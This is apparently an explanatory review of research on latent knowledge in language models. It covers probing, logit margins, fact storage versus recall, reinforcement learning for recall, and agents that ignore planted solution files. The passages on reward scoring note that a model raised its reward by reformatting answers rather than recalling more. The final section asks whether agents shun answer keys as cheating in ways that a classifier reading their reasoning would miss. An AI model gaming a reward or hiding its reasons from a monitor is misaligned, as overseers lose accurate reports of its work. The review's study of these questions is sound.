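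### Worked examples move the threshold

Putting a few solved problems in a prompt, known as few-shot prompting, often improves a model's answers. To test whether these examples teach the model how to do the task, Villuri and colleagues compared its margins on the same problems with and without four worked examples. The examples raised accuracy to about 82%, almost exactly what the new threshold had achieved. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples helped mainly by recentring the margins around zero, and did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

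Thinking probably did more than recentre the margins. It changed their order somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79, and raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

The threshold was misplaced for other prompts too. Across five models and 90 combinations of question wording, answer words and answer order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. Once the average was more than about 2 standard deviations from zero, the models did no better than chance, no matter how well their margins ranked the conclusions. A threshold chosen for one wording carried over only partly to others, so anyone using this method has to set it again for each prompt.

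Training on human feedback did not create the problem either. The version of Qwen3-0.6B that had only gone through pretraining already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Larger models from the same family mostly put the threshold in the right place:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
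| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. A simple accuracy test would have counted these answers as a lack of knowledge, although the problem had nothing to do with the model's judgement or its threshold.

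### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to choose between three explanations:

- If the margin ranks the cases well, the verdict has reached the output and the threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold or a few worked examples should fix it.
- If the probe does well but the margin doesn't, the activations carry the verdict but the output direction $u$ misses it. Suppose the valid conclusions have margins of 6, 4 and 1 and the invalid ones 5, 3 and 2. Then no threshold gets more than four of the six right, although some other combination of activations might separate them perfectly. (The researchers call this "concealment", but it involves no motive and no audience.)
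- If neither does well, there is no verdict that these methods can detect. The model may never have worked it out.

The third result is weaker than it sounds, because a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly or at a token that wasn't probed.

To check that their method could also give a negative result, the researchers had models follow an ant's moves across a grid and judge a statement of where it ended up. Each false position was the true end point of some other path, so the position alone did not reveal whether the statement was true. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, which was the closest their results came to showing a verdict that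 the output direction does not capture.

Some failures don't fit the scheme. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options (AUC 0.03). The model could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it had attached the letters to the wrong verdicts, which no change of threshold can correct.

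### How far does this undercut "Inside-Out"?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is a serious objection to any study that compares a probe only with a model's written answers, but a much weaker one to the work of Gekhman and colleagues, who had already compared their probe with output scores.

In fact, P(True) is a logit margin in another form. Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the scores of just two tokens, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so that

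$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = s_A - s_B.$$

This always rises with $m$, so P(True) and the margin rank answers in the same order. Adding the same number to every margin doesn't change that order, and therefore doesn't change $K$, so a misplaced threshold can't have produced their gap.

Model size can't explain the different results either, since the probe's advantage over the margin on the logic problems was only 0.008 at 8B, which is similar in size to the models in "Inside-Out". The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A model's output may reflect what the model has worked out internally much more reliably when it checks a conclusion against given premises than when it recalls who made an obscure bus. Neither team tested the other's task, so this remains a guess.

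The 40% figure still warrants some caution. By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. They also trained their probe on thousands of labelled answers but used P(True) without any training. A better checking prompt, or letting the model think before it judges an answer, might raise the external score and narrow the gap, while a better internal score than a single linear probe might widen it. The result is good evidence that these models' activations ranked answers better than their ordinary output scores did, but weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

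### Decodable information and used information

A probe is a separate program trained on its own labels to predict an answer from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but the model may never use that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can find information a network does not need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from these networks with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and they did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from word representations that an earlier system had learned. When the researchers started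 one network from random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. Large language models could similarly carry over unneeded information from pretraining.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in words. They trained a linear probe to read some property, then deleted the direction $w$ that the probe relied on:

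$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w, \qquad \|w\| = 1.$$

They repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

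BERT's last layer carried information about phrases that the final prediction didn't use. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the model had used it in earlier layers. Testing one layer on one task shows only that the information goes unused there.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a related split in current small models. They put a wrong intermediate result into a chain of arithmetic and asked the model to continue. Probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. Among the corrupted chains, the same probes could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the signal, because a signal that was equally strong in every corrupted chain could not have predicted which answers would be wrong, even if the models used it.

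### What else could a probe be reading?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model can correspond to random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and a small neural network scored 97.3%, but on the random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The neural network's high accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore little evidence about the language model, which is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

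Researchers now design the random labels to test for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state copied from a model's thinking would correct a direct answer. States from early in the thinking correct the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position controls for this. Probes with the real labels beat probes with shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

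The wording of a benchmark can also reveal which answers are correct. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. In HaluEval, a popular one, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a made-up one. A simple comparison of their wording had an AUC of 0.98 without access to a model, so the same score from a probe would not be evidence of internal knowledge. On a benchmark where models answered freely and the wording did not reveal which answers were correct, two trained probes still reached about 0.91. On another such benchmark, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

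The same problem arose when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. The 4B model's bad answers were often fragments, and ten simple features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a probe. Even in their main experiment, a probe given the conclusion without the premises had an AUC of 0.817, because many false conclusions sounded implausible. The best evidence that the model had checked the logic comes from conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. For these, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

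Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, controls for difficulty but not for wording. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and a classifier given only the text did so in 75%. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with scores from the model's own probabilities. A text-only classifier would be a useful addition, although short names of people and companies would give it little information.

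### Is it the model's own knowledge?

A probe may also pick up features of a question that any model would represent. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by using one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer a question correctly. On full test sets, these probes mostly did as well as probes on the second model's own activations. This doesn't rule out private knowledge, because the models got the same questions right or wrong about 75% to 80% of the time, so one model's chances of success were a good guide to another's.

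The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. This fits the idea that models store different facts but find the same mathematical problems difficult. It also suggests that probes predict correctness in large part by recognising hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

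Testing a probe on unfamiliar kinds of cases guards against another shortcut, learning the template of the training examples. This is why Villuri and colleagues always tested on a logical structure that the probe had not seen. Goel and colleagues trained their probes on four types of arithmetic error and tested them on a fifth, and the AUC stayed above 0.91. (Finding a probe that recognises truth on any subject is a much harder version of the same test.)

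### Changing the activations

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires an intervention, and testing for unused knowledge requires two. In the sales report example, removing the trace of the mismatch should make no difference when the model is correcting grammar, but should make its answer worse when the user asks whether the figures agree.

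*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows why a successful probe is a poor guide to where to intervene. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, on Gemma 2 9B while it followed instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Only 22 of the 200 features that mattered most to a truth probe were also among the 200 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with rates of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% respectively. The flips also did not make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 answers changed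 from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, which is closer to shifting the model's threshold for answering "True" than to bringing out knowledge.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used interventions to choose which part of a model's internal state to probe. They asked models whether a program was correct, copied a small part of the internal state from one case into another, and searched for the part that changed the second verdict to match the first. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on that part was better than the model's own confidence at predicting whether its verdict was right, with an AUC 0.11 higher on familiar programming languages and 0.09 higher on new ones. This is a much larger advantage than probes had over margins in the 8B logic model. Some of it may be a threshold effect, however, because the researchers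 did not recentre the confidence scores, and a model that leans towards YES will be overconfident in its YES verdicts. The advantage was not consistent in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and no method trained on one benchmark reliably predicted whether verdicts were right on another.

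## Why do models fail to recall facts they have stored?

A model may fail to recall a stored fact because it can retrieve the fact only when the prompt resembles the text it learned the fact from. For example, it may complete an encyclopedia sentence about a band's first concert, but fail to name the band when asked who first played at that venue. Thinking before answering recovers many such facts, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct recall recovers some.

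*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured storage and recall separately. An empty shelf is a fact that a model never stored, and a lost key is a fact that it stored but can't retrieve. An ordinary accuracy test counts both as wrong answers. The study used only the models' answers, so it could include commercial systems whose activations outsiders can't see.

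### Completing a passage and answering a question

One of the researchers' examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded a fact like this, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the word "Boardwalk", and ask it to continue. A chatbot might continue sensibly without naming the club, so they also try replacing the unfinished sentence with a direct question. The model isn't allowed to think first in either test, because thinking could let it work out the answer from other facts.

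The recall test consists of four questions, asked without the passage. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the source text and ask in different words where Oasis first played. The other two are reverse questions, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

The model answers each question $q$ eight times, and another model grades the answers. If $c_q$ answers are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q + i_q)$. The model has encoded a fact $f$ if

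$$\exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f: \; g(q) > 0.5,$$

and it knows the fact if

$$\forall\, q \in Q_f: \; g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two passage tests and $Q_f$ the four questions. Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight and always names the Boardwalk, but names Oasis only three times out of eight in one of the reverse questions. It has then encoded the fact but doesn't know it.

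The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models on it, with and without thinking, and collected more than 4 million graded answers.

### Five profiles of a fact

The results place each fact in one of five profiles for each model:

- **Direct recall:** the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model has encoded the fact but knows it only when it can think first.
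- **Recall failure:** the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the model fails the passage tests and doesn't know the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails the passage tests but answers the questions after thinking. It may have worked the answer out from other facts, or the passage tests may have missed something it had stored.

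The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

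Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such facts in models trained to think.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the share that it had encoded and could not recall directly rose from about 14% to 40%. Storage space may not limit models of this size. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study with artificial datasets, estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 7 billion parameters would hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

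The definitions make the gap look larger than an even-handed test would. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either passage test, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65%. For someone who asks only direct questions, its rate of failed recall without thinking would be about 17% of encoded facts, half the rate under the strict definition.

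### Rare facts and reversed questions

A fact's rarity affected whether models recalled it much more than whether they had stored it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones it had stored. Earlier researchers had mostly taken poor answers about obscure subjects as a sign that models had never stored the facts. That now seems wrong in most cases for the strongest models, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

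GPT-5 also recalled more of its encoded facts in answer to direct questions (82.9%) than reverse ones (74%). None of 104 comparisons between questions worded close to the source text and more natural versions showed a significant effect of wording. Recall thus seems to depend more on the name or context the model starts from than on the exact phrasing of the question.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences gave the description first, but almost never when they gave the name first. In the second case, it didn't even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one.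 The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, but all in the same order.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This evidence is tentative because no one outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on.

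Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation that follows from how pretraining scores a model. A sentence that puts A before B contributes the term

$$-\log P(B \mid A)$$

to the loss, but nothing that depends on $P(A \mid B)$. Training may therefore attach information about B to the model's representation of A without doing the reverse. Other experiments support this. In a test of reversed facts in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text, scored about 80%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training on text in both directions.

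Calderon and colleagues reinterpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. When they gave the models four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to produce the answer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can start from Oasis and retrieve the Boardwalk, the direction it learned. The result shows that the model has stored the fact in a usable form, but not that it has stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The experiments with invented facts suggest that such a link can be missing altogether.

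### Memorised biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found an even sharper split between storage and recall in small models they trained from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta. After training, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

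Average accuracy was 9.7%. More than half of that came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. Larger models and more repetition did not solve the problem. But when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

In the models trained on one biography per person, a probe could not identify the employer from the activations just after the person's name. It succeeded only at the word before the employer, when the model had already processed the birth date, home town, university and subject. The model had apparently learned that someone with all those attributes works at Meta, rather than that Anya does, so a question that contains only her name lacks most of the cues the model needs. In the models trained on varied biographies, the probe could identify all six attributes as soon as the name appeared.

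This may also explain why models recall rare facts poorly. A famous person's birthplace appears on many pages and is worded in many ways, while an obscure person's may appear in only one article and its copies. Calderon and colleagues didn't count how many different wordings of each fact the models had seen, so this explanation remains an inference.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that if a model memorises text word by word, fine-tuning may never make the knowledge in it extractable. Later results narrow this conclusion, which came from models that answered without thinking and were fine-tuned to imitate given answers. When larger models think before answering, they recall many facts that they miss when they answer directly, and reinforcement learning has recovered facts that imitation did not.

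### Does completing a passage show a usable fact?

The biographies also give the best reason to doubt WikiProfile's measure of encoding. A model that had memorised a single biography of Anya would pass a completion test on her employer but fail to answer a question about it. Frontier models have probably been trained on Wikipedia many times, and the passages in WikiProfile provide a median of 100 words of the original context. Putting a question at the end of the same passage doesn't remove the cues in its wording. A paraphrased passage would be a better test, but WikiProfile doesn't include one.

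Even so, the completion test detects more than memorised strings. Among facts that models trained to think could not recall directly, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of those that had passed the completion test, but less than 20% of those that had failed it. If passing showed only that a model could recite the text, it should not predict so well whether the model can later answer a different question. Some of the difference may arise because facts that pass are more common or otherwise easier. Thinking may also make memorised text usable by letting the model write out enough of the original context to reach the answer.

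The objection is strongest for the 11% to 12% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall even with thinking. For some of these facts, the models may be able to complete a passage and nothing more. The 95% to 98% figure is therefore better read as the share of facts the models have stored in some form than as the share they could use with the right prompt.

### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

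Thinking is useful in arithmetic because each step depends on the one before, whereas naming the club where Oasis first played involves no such steps. Yet *Thinking to Recall* tested models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and found no sign that thinking helped more with questions needing several steps than with simple ones.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made repeated answers more consistent in models trained to think, so it doesn't help these models merely by varying their answers until a correct one turns up by luck. The Gemma 3 models, which were prompted to think but not trained to, became less consistent, so luck may explain more of their gain.

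Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, whatever the thinking contains. *Thinking to Recall* replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a separate comparison, which suggests that filler can provide much of the improvement in a single answer. Across up to 100 attempts at each question, however, no amount of filler matched real thinking, and very long filler made answers worse.

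The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts, which the researchers call factual priming. With thinking switched off, the model said the tenth king of Nepal was "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed from this list the statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of facts helped considerably more than filler.

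Priming could also explain why thinking reduces the reversal curse. Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in its prompt. A model that is thinking can list bands, recall where each first played, and then find the answer in its own text. No one has shown that this happens in WikiProfile, but the model would only need to recall each fact in the direction it was stored.

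When a fact belongs to a hierarchy, a model can be more likely to recall it if it works through the hierarchy first. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description 54.1% of the time when it answered directly, and 71.7% when the prompt told it to go through the relevant part of the classification first.

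### When the intermediate facts are wrong

A model that primes itself with its own statements can also reach a wrong answer if those statements contain mistakes. For instance, if it left one king off its list, counting to ten would give the wrong name. To measure how often invented facts lead to wrong answers, *Thinking to Recall* took 100 samples of thinking for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all true, but in 26.4% of samples with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

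Much of that gap could come from the questions themselves, because an obscure subject makes both the intermediate facts and the answer harder to recall. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, plotting accuracy with false intermediate facts against accuracy with only true ones. A slope of 1 would indicate no difference, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This points to a real but smaller effect. The evidence is not conclusive, because some questions had as few as 10 samples of each kind, and random error in the rates would also pull the slope below 1.

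Choosing samples with only true facts would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the easier one. This needs an outside source to check the facts, so a model can't improve its recall this way on its own.

### Rewarding recall

If models recall facts poorly partly because training never rewarded them for it, rewarding recall should help. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, trivia questions instead of the usual mathematics and programming problems, and rewarded correct answers. The model could think before answering, but the reward depended only on its final answer.

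On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% by a lenient measure that counts a response as correct if it contains the correct answer. Accuracy also rose on collections not used in training, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of very difficult questions, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was within the noise.

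The gain on TriviaQA was much larger when measured by exact match, which requires an answer to be the same as a reference answer apart from details such as capital letters.

| Measure on TriviaQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by exact match | 36.5% | 63.6% |
| Correct by the lenient measure | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Correct only by the lenient measure | 23.6% | 6.4% |

The reward explains most of the difference. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the correct one earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The model also lost 0.1 if it failed to mark its answer in the required way. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model could double its reward without any improvement in recall by writing "Canberra" instead of "The capital is Canberra". About 17 points of the 27.1-point gain in exact matches came from a drop in the share of answers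 that were correct but in the wrong form. The remaining 10 or so points are a better estimate of how much recall improved.

Some of those 10 points may come from adapting to the style of TriviaQA, which would help explain why the gains elsewhere were smaller. The model's thinking also didn't become noticeably better. It was slightly longer on average, but the correct answer often just appeared earlier. The result supports the view that previous training left some knowledge unused because nothing rewarded using it, but it doesn't show how much of the original problem that explains.

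Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran a stricter test. They allowed no thinking, removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, and used a grader that accepted different wordings of a correct answer. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Training the models to imitate correct answers to the same questions helped much less.

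The training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce occasionally. After training, the models got a question right within one or two attempts about as often as they previously had within 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up. In *Thinking to Recall*, by contrast, the advantage of thinking often grew with the number of attempts.

Zhang and colleagues went furthest in separating recall from learning new facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it couldn't answer about obscure facts it had probably never seen. They then tested it on questions about different kinds of facts, which were common in web text but which it also couldn't recall before training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from zero to 10.1%, while training the model to imitate correct answers raised it to just under 1%. The training questions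 contained none of the tested facts, so the gain is good evidence of improved recall, although the model still missed about 90% of the test questions.

Reinforcement learning also needs some correct answers to reward. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the models scored about 4% to 5% on SimpleQA before training, and training did not consistently improve those scores.

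## Why do agents fail to act on information they already have?

An agent is a language model that issues a command, reads the result and then chooses the next command. Agents often fail to use information they have because they continue with a plan or habit that doesn't require it. This can happen even when the information is the complete solution to their task.

### Solutions in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a correct solution in the environment of each task in three agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real bugs from software projects, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps, such as managing email. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command whose help text stated that it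 "returns the complete solution to this task".

The researchers counted two events. An agent discovers the solution when the file name or the help text appears in the output it reads. It interacts with the solution when it issues any command that refers to it, even just to read it. If an event happens in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the chance that it happens at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

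Averaging this over tasks gives discovery@k and interaction@k. For example, if an agent uses the solution in 2 of 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 20% and interaction@3 is about 53%. The table shows single-attempt results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Found the solution | Used it | Tasks solved without a planted solution | Tasks solved with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
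| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

On AppWorld, the model saw the help text in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53%. Across the three main models in the study, agents on Terminal-Bench found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%.

The high discovery rate on AppWorld is unsurprising because the prompt told agents to list the available commands first. The agent used the solution in only 0.5% of runs there, too few to explain the 2.6-point gain in solved tasks. Differences of two or three points in this study may therefore be chance.

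### What changed the rate

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to use the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench. It used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Part of this increase came from finding the solution more often, but among runs in which it found the solution, the rate of use still rose from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, that rate stayed near zero at every setting.

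Instructions helped too. With a basic prompt, the model used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. This rose to 29% when the prompt told it to explore first, and to 37% when the prompt added that it must investigate every file it discovered. The main Terminal-Bench results use this last prompt, so even the 37% figure comes from an agent that was told to investigate the file. Some of what Engländer and colleagues call a lack of curiosity is therefore a failure to follow instructions.

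Giving agents an additional tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution. In one of the two programs that ran the agents on SWE-Bench, the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, and in the other it fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. The researchers suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing instead of looking around first. Agents without the editor may also have looked around more because they were making little progress. Taking tools away is a poor remedy, though, because agents in the first program solved only 5.8% of the original tasks without the editor, compared with 50.8% with it.

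To study the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model Command A Reasoning on different tasks. On AppWorld, a copy trained on a broad range of terminal tasks used the solution in 6.3% of runs, while a copy trained on AppWorld's own tasks used it in 3.7%. The narrowly trained copy solved more tasks on the first try (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broadly trained copy did slightly better over ten attempts. Narrow training doesn't always reduce use of the solution. On SWE-Bench, a copy trained on similar programming tasks used it more often than the broadly trained copy (21.5% against 14.8%), although the programming copy's result comes from a single training run.

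Engländer and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations agents learn from are too orderly. An expert's commands usually return what the expert was looking for, so a model that imitates them learns to fetch what its plan requires and gets little practice at changing the plan. Their own training data may have added to the problem, since they kept only the shortest successful demonstration of each task, which would tend to leave out detours. They tried three kinds of training meant to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none increased use of the solution.

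Ahn and colleagues found a similar habit in ordinary answers to flawed questions. They read 646 answers in which GPT-4 had missed a flaw that it recognised when asked. In about 35% of them, the model did the arithmetic without checking that the question made sense, and in about 25% it answered the part that could be answered and ignored the rest.

### Does using the solution look like cheating?

An agent might also leave the solution alone because using it looks like cheating. A file called solution.sh could be an answer key left behind by mistake, and many developers would want an agent not to touch it. The agent would then be behaving well, and the low rates would be weak evidence about unused knowledge.

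Engländer and colleagues tested a related idea, that agents suspect a trap. They took the runs in which an agent had found the solution but not used it, and had another model classify the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each sighting. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

| Agent's reasoning | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the solution | 50.0% | 78.3% | 96.8% |
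| Mentions it, with no plan to look | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Rejects it as a possible trap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefers to solve the task independently | 4.9% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Plans to look, but doesn't | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

None of these categories is for an agent that thinks using the solution would be cheating. If an agent had written that, the classifier would probably have recorded a preference for working independently, which was rare. It might instead have recorded a bare mention, and those make up nearly half the cases on Terminal-Bench. The published example of a bare mention looks like inattention, because the agent lists "solution" among the AppWorld apps, between the notes app and an expense-sharing app, then reads the help for the phone app. However, training may have made a model reluctant to exploit an answer key without making it any more likely to say so, and a classifier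 that reads only the reasoning would miss this.

Changing the file's name gives better evidence about why agents don't open it. On Terminal-Bench, agents opened the solution just as often when it was called README.md (37.5%) as when it was called solution.sh (37.1%). An agent that avoids answer keys has no reason to avoid a README, so reluctance to cheat probably wasn't lowering the rate much. The prompt had also told agents to inspect every file. But on SWE-Bench, agents opened the file no more often when its name identified it as the solution to that specific task, to be read first, than when it was called SOLUTION.sh (7.0% against 8.4%). If agents were simply overlooking the file, the more explicit name should have helped.

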